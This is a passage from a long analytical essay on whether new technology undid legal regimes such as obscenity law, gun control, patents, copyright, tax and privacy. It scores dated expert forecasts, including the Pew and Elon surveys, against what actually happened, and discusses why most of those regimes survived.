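1. The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
2. It shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, as state law defines it.
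3. It has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The community standard for obscenity suited publishers who could choose where to send their magazines. In 1994 a jury in Memphis convicted a California couple who ran a computer bulletin board that people in Tennessee could reach by telephone. That year the lawyer Mike Godwin argued that local standards made little sense for a network, since the strictest town's standard might limit what everyone else could see.

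The strictest town's standards did not prevail. Federal prosecutors in the 1990s concentrated on images of child abuse. The obscenity task force that the Bush administration set up in 2005 won a few convictions before the Justice Department closed it in 2011. Congress never repealed the federal obscenity statutes, but prosecutors almost stopped enforcing them against ordinary pornography for adults. The internet contributed by multiplying the number of publishers and putting many of them abroad. Prosecutors' priorities and more tolerant juries also contributed, and nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

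Attempts to keep the same material from children failed in court for years. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a federal law meant to do this was probably unconstitutional because it burdened adults too heavily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). On 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the court reviewed the Texas age-check law less strictly and upheld it by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*). The law covers websites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Texas defines such material by adapting the 1973 test, including its use of community standards, to children.

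New technology had earlier helped make obscenity law hard to enforce. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, however, treated the spread of smartphones and streaming as a reason to allow a new version of that law, because both had made pornography so easy for teenagers to find.

The revived rule is narrower than the one that lapsed, because Texas adults may see the material once they prove their age. The EFF calls the ruling a blow to adults' free speech but stresses that the ruling's reasoning covers only certain sexual material, not age limits in general. Some large sites withdrew from Texas rather than check users' ages. Obscenity law has therefore adapted where children are concerned, while the ban on obscene material for adults remains mostly unenforced.

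### Guns and patented goods made at home

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, fired a plastic pistol he had made on a 3D printer and put the design files online. He claimed that printed guns would end gun control, because governments could not stop people from having something they could download. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered him to remove them, citing the same munitions rules it had applied to Karn's floppy disk. He complied, but copies kept circulating.

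Wilson's technical premise was partly right. His pistol fired one shot at a time and sometimes broke, but enthusiasts have since published designs for semi-automatic weapons that need only printed parts and hardware-shop materials. Rebels in Myanmar have used one of these designs.

Most Americans who made guns at home in these years used kits of nearly finished parts rather than 3D printers. Sellers did not treat the kits as firearms, so they supplied them without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 suspected home-made guns to federal officials for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and about 27,500 in 2023. Part of the rise may be due to police getting better at recognising these guns, which were still only about 4% of the guns traced in 2021.

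In 2022 federal officials decided that kits a buyer could readily turn into a working gun were firearms under the Gun Control Act of 1968. Sellers would need a licence and would have to put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion described a kit that a novice had turned into a pistol in 21 minutes. Polymer80, the best-known maker of kits, had already closed because of lawsuits.

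The decision covers companies that sell gun parts but does little about people who print their own guns. Police in 20 cities recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and about 325 in 2024, according to figures collected by Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control. Police said the man charged with killing the head of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024 was carrying a partly printed pistol.

About fifteen states had rules on home-made guns by 2025, and many of these states require owners to add serial numbers. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed making manufacturers equip 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. The state could then regulate companies, but a printer has trouble distinguishing a gun part from a harmless bracket, and users can often replace its software.

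Countries that restrict gun ownership as well as sales depend less on such measures. In 2014, a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for printing revolvers. Wilson's legal conclusion has been wrong so far, though he gave no date for it.

Others expected 3D printing to undo patents, since people would share designs for patented objects as they had shared songs. In 2013 the research firm Gartner forecast that 3D printing would cost owners of intellectual property at least $100 billion a year by 2018. Losses that large are hard to believe, because the entire 3D printing industry, including machines, materials and services, had sales of only about $10 billion in 2018.

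The comparison with songs was weak because a song file is the finished product, while a design file still needs a machine, material, hours of printing and some skill. Most people find it easier to buy the object. Home printers cannot make drugs, computer chips or engines, which account for many of the most valuable patents. Patents also covered the printers. Cheap machines spread after a central patent held by the manufacturer Stratasys expired in 2009, and in 2024 the company sued Bambu Lab, a leading maker of home printers, over later patents.

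### What the rules that gave way had in common

Some of these rules were narrow, which made them easier to abandon if a government already wanted to. Canada could delete one section of its election law without disturbing the rest, whereas ending copyright or income tax would disrupt industries or government budgets. But narrow rules can last. France still forbids publishing election results before its last polling stations close at 8 p.m., although Belgian and Swiss websites have released early estimates and Twitter users passed them on in code in 2012.

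Medallions and export licences both limited who could enter a market, so anyone who found another way in could start winning customers at once. New York's rules on short stays in private flats similarly limited who could offer tourist accommodation, and Airbnb evaded them for years. In September 2023 the city began requiring hosts to register and barred booking platforms from processing payments for those who had not. Short-stay listings fell by more than 80%. A city can therefore keep limiting access to a market despite a popular app if it makes the app's owner enforce the limits.

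People could also switch easily to something the rule did not control, such as a foreign encryption program, a car booked through an app or a pornography site abroad. Napster was just as easy for music fans to switch to, yet copyright survived.

The lack of a company to hold responsible only partly explains why these rules gave way. Canada could not prosecute everyone who might post an election result, and nobody could recall PGP. But encryption controls and taxi rules also gave way, even though authorities could easily hold a large firm responsible in each case. Microsoft obeyed the encryption controls while lobbying against them, and Uber was a conspicuous company with an office in New York. Gun laws, meanwhile, can still punish the owner of a printed gun when no company has sold it.

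The most promising explanation for why technology displaced these rules is that their defenders were weak. By 2012 Canada's own electoral officer wanted the results ban gone, and the US Justice Department had closed its obscenity task force. In 2015 New York's mayor dropped a plan to limit app cars after Uber campaigned against it. The encryption controls are the counterexample, since the FBI, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies all defended them but were outweighed by software companies, civil liberties groups and most of the House. The balance between a rule's defenders and opponents can also change. New York adopted its limit on app cars three years after the mayor dropped his plan, once drivers had organised, and Texas found enough support for age checks after two decades of failed federal attempts.

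## Expert surveys with fixed dates, and how long-range forecasts do in general

Most of the forecasts covered so far came from individuals with strong opinions, and many had no date. The largest sets of dated forecasts on these subjects come from surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran with Elon University from 2004 onwards. Janna Anderson, who compiled Elon's database of old predictions, worked on them with Lee Rainie of Pew. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about 2014, 2020 or 2025, years that have all now passed.

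### Who took part

For the 2004 survey reported in *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) emailed a list of experts and asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues, and 1,286 people answered. Later surveys also drew on people whose early-1990s predictions Elon University had collected, members of bodies such as the Internet Society, and people on Pew's mailing list.

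None of these surveys used a random sample, and every report warned that its results described only the people who had answered. For *The Future of Privacy* (2014), Pew Research Center invited more than 12,000 people, and about one in five (2,511) answered a question about privacy law and technology. About 84% of respondents lived in North America, and only 2% described themselves as legislators, politicians or lawyers. The answers therefore show what people who built and studied the internet expected of the law, but very little about what lawyers expected.

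Expertise made no visible difference to the answers on copyright. *The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008) counted 578 experts separately from 618 other respondents, and 31% of both the experts and the whole group agreed with the copyright statement.

The table compares each statement with what happened and does not grade the respondents. Percentages add up to less than 100 where people skipped a statement or challenged its wording.

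| Statement | Asked | For | Agreed | Disagreed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users can easily copy digital products, free and anonymously | 2004 | 2014 | 50% | 23% | Partly right |
| Arrests based on surveillance through networked devices increase | 2004 | 2014 | 59% | 15% | Probably right |
| Other groupings replace national boundaries | 2006 | 2020 | 52% | 44% | Wrong |
| Greater visibility of everyone's lives does more good than harm | 2006 | 2020 | 46% | 49% | Impossible to score |
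| Strict copy protection dominates, with automatic billing | 2008 | 2020 | 31% | 61% | Wrong |
| People are comfortable with exposure and more forgiving | 2008 | 2020 | 44% | 45% | Partly right |
| Anonymous online activity is sharply curtailed | 2010 | 2020 | 41% | 55% | Partly right |
| A trusted privacy-rights infrastructure exists | 2014 | 2025 | 45% | 55% | Wrong |

The score for arrests is only "probably right" because nobody counts arrests by the kind of evidence used. But police used phone location records far more in 2014 than in 2004, as the *Carpenter* case showed.

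### Four claims in one statement

The 2008 copyright statement combined four claims about 2020, which Pew Research Center printed in full:

1. Legislatures, courts and companies have put strict controls on content.
2. Owners automatically bill people who use their works.
3. Internet providers automatically report customers who try to get round the system.
4. People who object that this harms free speech or innovation rarely succeed.

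The first claim was partly right, since copy protection had lasted in streaming and games but not in songs sold one at a time. Billing was automatic for subscribers, but they paid a streaming company a flat monthly fee rather than paying owners for each use. The claim about internet providers was wrong. Large American providers passed copyright owners' warnings on to customers but did not report those customers to the authorities, and their joint warning scheme ended in 2017. The claim about protest is the hardest to judge, because protesters defeated the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2012, but the European Parliament passed a copyright directive in 2019 despite large marches and a petition with about five million signatures.

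The statement as a whole was wrong, so the 61% who disagreed were right, but people could disagree for opposite reasons. Dan Lynch, the founder of an online payments company, wrote that copyright was "a dead duck in a digital world", and he was as wrong about copyright as Bowie. Others thought copyright would survive but the controls would not stop all copying. According to Elon University's *The 2008 Survey*, Anthony Rutkowski, a co-founder of the Internet Society, expected little change by 2020. His forecast was close to the truth.

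A statement that joins several claims is also less likely to be true than it sounds. Suppose a respondent thought each of the four claims had a 70% chance of coming true, independently of the others. The chance of all four would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the respondent should have rejected the statement even though each part seemed likely.

The written comments are often more useful than the percentages because each makes a definite claim. Peter Eckart, who ran health information technology at a public health institute in Illinois, wrote that most people would pay monthly for popular music, films and television and use them on any approved device. He added that young people and "reprobates" would try to get round the system, and that most of what subscribers received would "suck". Apart from the judgement of quality, this is a good description of 2020. He named Netflix, which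 had only recently begun streaming, as one of the services people would use. He had no special knowledge of copyright and said he was relying almost entirely on his own experience.

Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology, expected internet providers to add a monthly arts fee to their bills and copyright owners to share the money according to use. No such general fee appeared, but streaming companies use a similar method, dividing their subscription income largely by number of plays. Scott Smith, a consultant, expected locked content to be in the minority in mass-market entertainment, but streaming has made it the majority.

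The 2004 statement on copying had similar flaws. In 2014 people could easily copy films and music for free, but not anonymously. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, complained that the statement did not say whether the copying would be legal. In comments collected by Elon University, another respondent objected that being able to copy is different from doing it. The journalist and security expert Simson Garfinkel hoped most people would find it easier to pay, and by 2020 most music listeners did. Jonathan Band, a lawyer, wrongly thought copy protection would stop the copying.

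### Privacy and borders

The 2006 privacy statement combined a forecast that everyone's life would become more visible, which was largely right, with a value judgement that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks by 2020, which can't be checked against any record. Scott Hollenbeck, an engineer at VeriSign, agreed with the forecast but not the judgement. In comments published by Elon University, Glenn Ricart, a trustee of the Internet Society, found it hard to know whether his answer was "agree" or "disagree". *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) acknowledged that many of the 742 respondents agreed with one part of a statement and disagreed with another.

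The 2008 version made this worse by adding that people would forgive each other's past mistakes and that news sites would run popular daily corrections to repair damaged reputations. The corrections never became a regular feature. People do share more, but they have not become comfortable with it. Pew Research Center partly attributed the almost even split to the number of issues in the statement.

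In 2010 the researchers asked respondents to choose between two opposed statements, which the Pew Internet & American Life Project called "tension pairs", so rejecting one meant accepting the other. On anonymity, 55% thought people would still be able to communicate anonymously in 2020, while 41% thought anonymous activity would be sharply curtailed. Both statements turned out to be partly true, because a determined person could still stay anonymous, but most people used accounts and phones that identified them.

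The question for 2025 was whether lawmakers and technology companies would have built a privacy system that was secure, trusted, popular, easy to use and good for business. The 55% of respondents who said no were right. The strongest case for "yes" is the EU's data protection law and the laws modelled on it, but the system had to meet every condition, and the public does not trust it.

Several people who commented on this question predicted both what law would do and what it would not. According to Elon University, John Savage, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought a trusted worldwide system was impossible but expected democracies to make agreements protecting personal data in commerce. He did not expect them to give up surveillance for national security. The EU and the United States have since made two such agreements, one of which is still in force, and intelligence agencies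 on both sides still collect data. Vint Cerf, one of the experts in the Yahoo case, correctly expected companies to adopt end-to-end encryption and two-step logins.

Others were too confident that the law would give way. Brian Behlendorf, who helped develop the software that runs many websites, expected people to stop regarding their location in public as personal data. Four years later the Supreme Court protected that kind of information. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote that digital assistants would be so useful that restricting them would be "out of the question". In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million to settle US charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long. Varian's forecast in the 2006 survey was better. He called privacy technologically obsolete but expected social norms and law to "dampen out the worst excesses".

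The majority's worst forecast was about borders. In 2006, 52% agreed that by 2020 the free flow of information would completely blur national boundaries, and that city-states, corporate groupings and other networks would replace them. In spring 2020 most governments closed or restricted their borders because of the pandemic. Some respondents may have agreed only with the statement's opening, which said that the internet lets individuals work and compete worldwide. Robert Shaw, an adviser at the International Telecommunication Union, more accurately expected countries to build "national walled gardens" while also cooperating more.

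### Why 45% in agreement is not a 45% chance

Researchers usually score forecasts of single events with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Someone who had given the 2008 copyright statement a 20% chance would score (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and someone who had given it 90% would score 0.81. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Averaging over many forecasts shows whether someone does better than that.

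Nobody can calculate a Brier score for these surveys, because the percentages show how many people chose each answer but not how sure they were. In 2014, 45% of the 2,511 respondents said "yes". That result could have come from 1,130 people who were certain of success and 1,381 who were certain of failure. If every respondent had put the chance at exactly 45%, each would have thought "no" more likely, and the survey would have recorded 0% for "yes". The 45% result therefore can't be scored as a 45% forecast, which would get about 0.20.

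### What other studies of long-range forecasts found

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more are, and found very little he could trust. Vague wording was one obstacle. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and the organisers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the results. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but some of the same problems made its results hard to learn from.

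Another obstacle was the lack of a baseline, a simple rule to compare the forecasters with. A high proportion of correct forecasts means little if the questions were easy. One possible baseline for the Pew and Elon surveys is to reject every statement that predicts a large change. This would have matched the majority on copyright in 2008 and privacy in 2014, and beaten it on borders, but it would have failed on mobile phones. In 2008, when only about one phone in nine could go online, 81% of respondents agreed that phones would be most people's main connection to the internet by 2020, and they were largely right.

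In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research classed several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein as right, wrong or too close to call, in one of the larger attempts to check old forecasts. Excluding the unclear cases, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were right, and about a third of Heinlein's. Whether this is a good record depends on how bold the predictions were. The three writers are famous partly because some of their predictions came true, so futurists in general may have done worse.

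The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by writing the questions himself and asking for probabilities. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, 284 experts made roughly 28,000 forecasts, mostly for one to five years ahead. Specialists were barely more accurate than people from other fields, and often failed to beat simple rules such as assuming past rates of change would continue. Accuracy fell for more distant dates, but the book had almost no data on forecasts beyond five years.

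Some of Tetlock's questions had deadlines 25 years away. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts after the last deadline had passed. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes to particular countries' borders.

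On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders the scores were 0.097 and 0.092, so specialist knowledge gave no advantage. Both groups did better than a forecaster who gave every country the average rate of change. That forecaster would have scored about 0.08 on weapons and 0.13 on borders. But as the dates became more distant, both groups' errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on weapons.

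The evidence is thin, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly and rarely, which gave forecasters a fair chance. Legal regimes also change slowly, but nobody has run a comparable test on them.

The study also explains how risk should add up over time. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Many people instead give roughly their short-term estimate for every period, which understates the long-term risk. If a legal regime had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance would be 18% over ten years and 40% over twenty-five. For Bowie's ten-year forecast about copyright to be even 90% likely, the yearly chance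 would have had to be about 21%.

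## The scores side by side, and why most regimes survived

Bowie's forecast about copyright was close on the technology and wrong about the law, as were many others. The table lists it with nineteen other forecasts made between 1983 and 2015. A dash means the forecaster made no claim of that kind. McNealy and Zuckerberg are missing because neither said what would happen to privacy law.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Due | Technical | Behavioural | Legal |
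|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1983 | Copyright becomes unworkable for electronic texts | None | Right | – | Wrong |
| Barlow | 1994 | Copyright collapses | About 2004 | Partly | Partly | Wrong |
| Frezza | 1994 | Governments can no longer enforce income tax | Soon after people earn online | Partly | Partly | Wrong |
| Rose | 1995 | Copyright survives copying that nobody can trace | None | Partly | Wrong | Right |
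| Jaszi | 1995 | Congress keeps extending copyright | None | – | – | Wrong |
| Barlow | 1996 | Governments cannot enforce their laws online | None | Partly | Wrong | Wrong |
| Johnson and Post | 1996 | National law cannot govern most online activity | None | Partly | Partly | Wrong |
| Stefik | 1996 | Software gives owners close control over copies | None | Wrong | Partly | Wrong |
| National Research Council | 1996 | Export controls cannot stop private use of encryption | "In the long run" | Right | Right | Right |
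| Rees-Mogg | 1996 | Taxes fall to about 20% of GDP | 2005–2010 | Partly | Partly | Wrong |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg | 1997 | Paying income tax at 1997 rates becomes a choice | Soon after 2000 | Partly | Partly | Wrong |
| The Economist | 1997 | Mobile firms pay less tax and workers pay more | None | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Kobrin | 1997 | Governments can track money only by restricting privacy | None | Partly | – | Right |
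| Brin | 1998 | Laws against collecting data are futile | 2008–2018 | Partly | – | Wrong |
| Goldsmith | 1998 | States regulate the internet through people and firms in their territory | None | Right | Right | Right |
| Lessig | 1998 | Code displaces national rules | None | Right | Partly | Wrong |
| Froomkin | 2000 | Privacy law can work if it comes soon | "Soon" | Partly | Right | Partly |
| Bowie | 2002 | Copyright no longer exists | 2012 | Right | Partly | Wrong |
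| Wilson | 2013 | Printed guns end gun control | None | Partly | Partly | Wrong |
| Wright and De Filippi | 2015 | Smart contracts take over from national law | None | Partly | Partly | Wrong |

On behaviour, Lessig gets "partly" because software does govern the many people who never try to get round it, but anyone who objects can buy a VPN. Wilson gets "partly" because people did print guns, though far more used kits. Barlow gets "wrong" for his 1996 forecast because he expected people online to settle disputes under shared customs. Boyle thinks this might have worked for a small group of early users, but not for a network that includes most of the world's population.

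On the technology, five forecasts were right, thirteen partly right and one wrong. On behaviour, three were right, eleven partly right and two wrong. On the law, four were right, two partly right and fourteen wrong. The contrast is sharpest among the thirteen forecasts that technology would end a working regime or take over its job, of which twelve were at least partly right about the technology and none about the law. Only the National Research Council correctly forecast that a rule would give way, and it was writing about one set of export controls.

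This sample was hand-picked and favours famous people with a clear argument. The rows are not independent. Barlow and Rees-Mogg each appear twice, and all three forecasts of tax collapse rest on the same argument about untraceable income. "Partly right" is a broad category that covers two thirds of the technical marks. A fairer sample would need a register of predictions recorded before anyone knew the results. Brin, one of the forecasters in the table, asked for such a register in *Accountability for Everyday Prophets*.

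Some scores are open to dispute. Johnson and Post could get "partly" on the law for foreseeing platforms' own rules, and so could Pool for his point about royalties. A stricter scorer would also call all three forecasts of tax collapse wrong on the technology, because online payments do leave records. These changes would narrow the gap but leave it wide, with nine of the thirteen forecasts at least partly right about the technology and two about the law.

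Anupam Chander and Madhavi Sunder, two law professors writing in Boyle's symposium, also conclude that Barlow was right about where the economy would go and wrong to think that intellectual property would not follow.

### New intermediaries for old

Many of the forecasters expected the internet to remove intermediaries, and with them the state's means of enforcement. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that governments were still in control because they could coerce intermediaries on their own territory, according to a review by Movius (2007). Another review, by Salons, quotes their remark that government coercion is "the most important thing missing from most predictions" of where globalisation will lead.

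One of Goldsmith and Wu's examples is Jon Postel, the engineer who looked after the internet's system of names and numbers. In January 1998 he asked eight operators of the internet's central directory computers to get their data from his machine instead of the one run by the American government's contractor. Within hours Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, threatened him with legal consequences, and Postel reversed the change.

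The book explains how states use intermediaries, but not why an open network produced so many of them. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who had high hopes for volunteer-run projects, offers a reason in Boyle's symposium. Companies and governments can keep up a deliberate effort for longer than scattered users can. Early users valued the freedom to run their own software and websites, but most later users could not use that freedom or did not care to, so they took the convenient service. For most of them, phones with a company's app store have replaced the open computer and browser. Wikipedia is one of the few large exceptions.

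This account fits tax especially well, because Amazon, Airbnb, Coinbase and foreign banks all hold records that a tax office can demand. It also fits Napster, Yahoo and the Brazilian ban on X.

The Cox ruling is awkward for this explanation because record companies have lost their hold over access providers, the one kind of intermediary that every internet user needs (Jones Day, *ISPs Off the Hook*, 2026). If copyright depended on the liability of those providers, it should now start to weaken. The law firm Perkins Coie doubts that much will change. Its *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026) predicts that most providers will keep following the safe harbor rules for the extra protection. Justice Sotomayor expects the opposite. Eight months after the ruling, it is too early to tell who is right.

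Music revenue has grown since 2014, which suggests that the ruling matters less than it seems to. Streaming services collected that money, and they cooperate with copyright owners because they need the songs. A legal regime benefits more from an intermediary with its own reason to obey than from one that has to be sued for eight years.

A state also has to be able to reach the intermediary. *Infrastructural power*, an article on how states try to control the internet, lists six strategies for governments that worry about who holds the internet's key points. They can pay for new connections that avoid a point, put a neutralising layer around it, break it up, share out its governance, hijack it or build smaller local ones. Governments would have little reason to use these strategies if every state could give orders to the large firms, as Brazil did to X.

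The largest gap in the explanation is that the taxi and encryption rules gave way even though officials could have gone after a big company. So officials need to be willing to act, as well as have a firm to act against.

### Forecasts that helped to defeat themselves

Some forecasts of ruin may have moved legislators to prevent it. The sociologist Robert Merton described predictions of this kind in a 1936 essay, which *Reverse Tinkerbell Example* (Healy, 2003) calls the modern source of the idea. Healy was answering a blog post by David Post, who co-wrote *Law and Borders* and wanted to call this the "reverse Tinkerbell effect", because belief makes the fairies in *Peter Pan* more real but keeps these predictions from coming true. Brin prefers "self-preventing prophecy", and his main example is George Orwell, who foresaw a dark future that never arrived (*The Self-Preventing Prophecy*).

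A forecast defeats itself only if people act because of it, and the order of events is not enough to establish that. The evidence that people did so is good for the DMCA, since copyright owners lobbied for it with forecasts much like Barlow's. It is fairly good for Facebook, whose theory about privacy norms led to the settlement that restricted the company. It is weak for tax, since the laws that exposed offshore accounts followed leaks from the banks, more than ten years after *The Sovereign Individual*.

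Lawmakers passed later copyright laws more in response to complaints about losses than in response to forecasts. Pamela Samuelson and Kathryn Hashimoto, also in Boyle's symposium, list several of these laws. In 2018 Congress revised the licensing rules for online music services and extended federal protection to recordings made before 1972. In 2019 the European Union made sites such as YouTube directly liable for infringing uploads unless they license or block the material, a break with the notice-and-takedown rules of the 1990s.

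But although legislators listened to copyright owners' fears of ruin, they turned down most of what the owners asked for. Zittrain recalls two proposals that failed: a 2002 bill that would have required copy protection in all computing equipment, and a plan to stop cameras and recorders from capturing anything that carried a hidden signal.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by saying what will happen if nobody responds. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this for climate change, where warnings of disaster have helped bring about investment that makes disaster less likely. Kobrin and Froomkin both wrote conditional forecasts, and neither has a "wrong" score in the table. Two cases prove little, though, and a conditional forecast is less likely to be wrong because it claims less.

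### Partial enforcement and organised defenders

Rose and Goldsmith both argued in the 1990s that a law can work without catching everyone. Boyle illustrates this with his law school's car park. When it is full, his colleagues park in the fire lanes, but he has never seen one use a space reserved for disabled drivers, although both are equally illegal. He thinks that for a while people treated file sharing like parking in the fire lane, as a small risk with no shame attached.

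Software companies prospered despite widespread piracy, which shows how much infringement a legal regime can withstand. Samuelson and Hashimoto wrote in 2019 that software piracy was at least as common as it had been when Barlow questioned his audiences, and they cited an estimate that unlicensed programs were worth $46.3 billion. That estimate treats every pirated copy as a lost sale, so the real loss was smaller.

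Partial enforcement alone cannot explain why a rule survives, because failing rules are also only partly enforced. Prosecutors enforced obscenity law only partly before they almost stopped, and European regulators enforce the cookie consent rule only partly. A partly enforced rule survives when enough people still comply for it to serve its purpose. For fifteen years, it was hard to tell whether enough people complied with music copyright for it to do so.

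A more cynical explanation is that record companies, film studios and publishers had the money to pay for lobbyists and decades of lawsuits. Jessica Litman, a copyright scholar at the University of Michigan, writes in Boyle's symposium that Barlow may have underestimated the "tenacity" of established copyright owners, who survived bad bets and a lot of spending on stupid projects.

Organisation seems to matter more than wealth in deciding which laws pass and survive. The best example is privacy law, which spread to most of the world even though the richest companies would mostly have preferred less of it. Wealth also failed to save the lenders behind New York's taxi medallions, or to get the Stop Online Piracy Act passed. Finance ministries defend tax law, while regulators, campaigners and (in Illinois) lawyers paid from the damages defend privacy law. New York's app drivers won their minimum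 pay once they had organised.

### Old rules with wider meanings

Judges kept some regimes going by reading old words broadly. Litman's example is the word "copy". Barlow thought copyright could not survive once works left their physical containers, and she describes how owners persuaded some courts to imagine new containers:

1. The American copyright statute defines copies as "material objects" that hold a work.
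2. Owners argued that a computer's memory chip is a material object, so a work that appears in the memory, even briefly, is a copy.
3. Courts that accepted this gave owners a say over almost any use of a digital work, since a computer cannot show a file without loading it.
4. Owners then sold files under licences, and argued that a customer who has only a licence may not pass the file on, as the buyer of a printed book may.

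Copyright law therefore treats a file as a copy when someone infringes but not when someone wants to resell it, which Litman calls "a neat trick". In 2018 an appeals court ruled against ReDigi, a marketplace for second-hand music files. Litman is a critic of the wide reading, and its defenders point out that a work can stay in a computer's memory for as long as the computer is on.

Courts have also narrowed old rules, as in the Netcom, Cox and Tornado Cash cases. Judicial interpretation keeps a regime usable, but it does not reliably favour the people who want it enforced.

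With so few regimes to compare, nobody can separate these explanations cleanly. The one that covers most cases is that officials could reach a firm that handled the activity, and an organised group kept pressing them to do it. Copyright and income tax met both conditions, while Canada's ban on early election results met neither by 2012. The encryption controls met both and still fell, so the two together don't guarantee that a regime survives.

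### Law lag

Nearly every forecast of collapse relied on the idea that law lags behind technology, a lag Barlow had called permanent. Academics call this the "pacing problem", a phrase that appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. The claim is older than the internet. "There has always been a pacing problem," the bioethicist Wendell Wallach says in an article republished by the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), though he and others worry that the pace is now quicker.

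Technology Liberation Front also published a reply. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that a society adopts new technology only as fast as it can adapt to it, so technology cannot outpace us. This is true of users but less obviously true of legislatures. Millions of people adapted to Napster within months, while the courts took about two years to shut it down.

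In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017), Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of law and technology, disputes the premise that technology drives law. She traces its popularity in internet law partly to a quarrel of the 1990s. Judge Frank Easterbrook had mocked the subject as "the law of the horse", a heap of unrelated cases about one object, and its scholars defended their field by stressing how new the internet was. In their account, a technology arrives, disrupts society, exposes the failings of existing law and forces a change. Jones reasons that if technology drives law in this way, the same sequence should appear wherever the technology goes.

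A new technology does not by itself determine how people use it or how the law responds. Bi Sheng invented movable type in China about four centuries before Gutenberg, but printers there kept using carved woodblocks until the nineteenth century. Europe had presses for centuries before it had copyright laws. Two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, proposed a right to privacy in 1890, partly because of the new hand-held camera, but that camera cost $25, developing each roll cost another $10, and cheap cameras came later. In the United States, inventors could patent a mouse they had engineered to develop cancer, but Canada's Supreme Court refused the patent under a statute with almost identical wording.

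Jones shows convincingly that a technology does not dictate which law a country will have. This refutes the argument of Barlow and of Johnson and Post, who argued from the nature of the network that national law would end. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that legislatures are slow, since a country can choose its own response but do so twenty years late.

The cases in earlier sections suggest that the delay has no fixed length. It ran from four years for the DMCA to 26 for sales tax on distant sellers, and the Illinois law on face scans came before Facebook's system. These examples were hand-picked, but we would not see them if the gap always widened.

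Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, asks what exactly goes wrong with a rule when technology changes. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes four problems. The internet produced all of them:

1. New conduct may need a new rule. Data protection laws are an example.
2. Nobody may know how an old rule applies. The Netcom copyright case is an example.
3. A rule may cover too much or too little. New York's medallion law missed cars that passengers hailed with an app.
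4. The reason for a rule may have gone. Canada's ban assumed that officials could keep results from reaching the west.

Only the fourth is obsolescence. Forecasters of collapse tended to see real uncertainty and gaps and declare that the whole regime had lost its purpose. But courts can resolve uncertainty, and legislatures can redraft rules that miss their target. Copyright was meant to pay authors for works that other people can copy, and cheaper copying, if anything, strengthened the case for it.

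In a second article, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), Bennett Moses argues that claims that law cannot keep up "overstate the extent of the problem", because most old rules apply to new things without difficulty. When a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email was a signature, it followed earlier cases about telegrams. Easier questions, such as whether traffic laws cover cars with electric windows, attract no articles at all. She gives examples but no count, so "most" is a judgement, but her argument is a sensible warning to anyone who collects examples of legal failure.

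There is also a case for legislating slowly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the larger danger is how legislators respond to a new technology, because rules written in a hurry for one invention are less durable and general than older law. The 1996 ban on indecent speech online supports this, since the Supreme Court struck it down within about sixteen months. The sales tax case does not, because two decades of waiting mostly helped large online shops.

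### Whether law was inevitable

Julie Cohen goes further than Jones and Bennett Moses and writes of the "practical inevitability of law". She argues in Boyle's symposium that freedom through the absence of law "was never really in the cards", and that the substitutes Barlow's followers proposed all turn out to need institutions. Anonymity protects people who spread hatred as well as it protects dissidents. WikiLeaks published secrets without the checks that newspapers apply. Cryptocurrency, which some supporters hoped would replace the state, has served speculators far more than anyone else. She writes that anonymous dissent works as a safety valve inside a legal system but cannot replace one.

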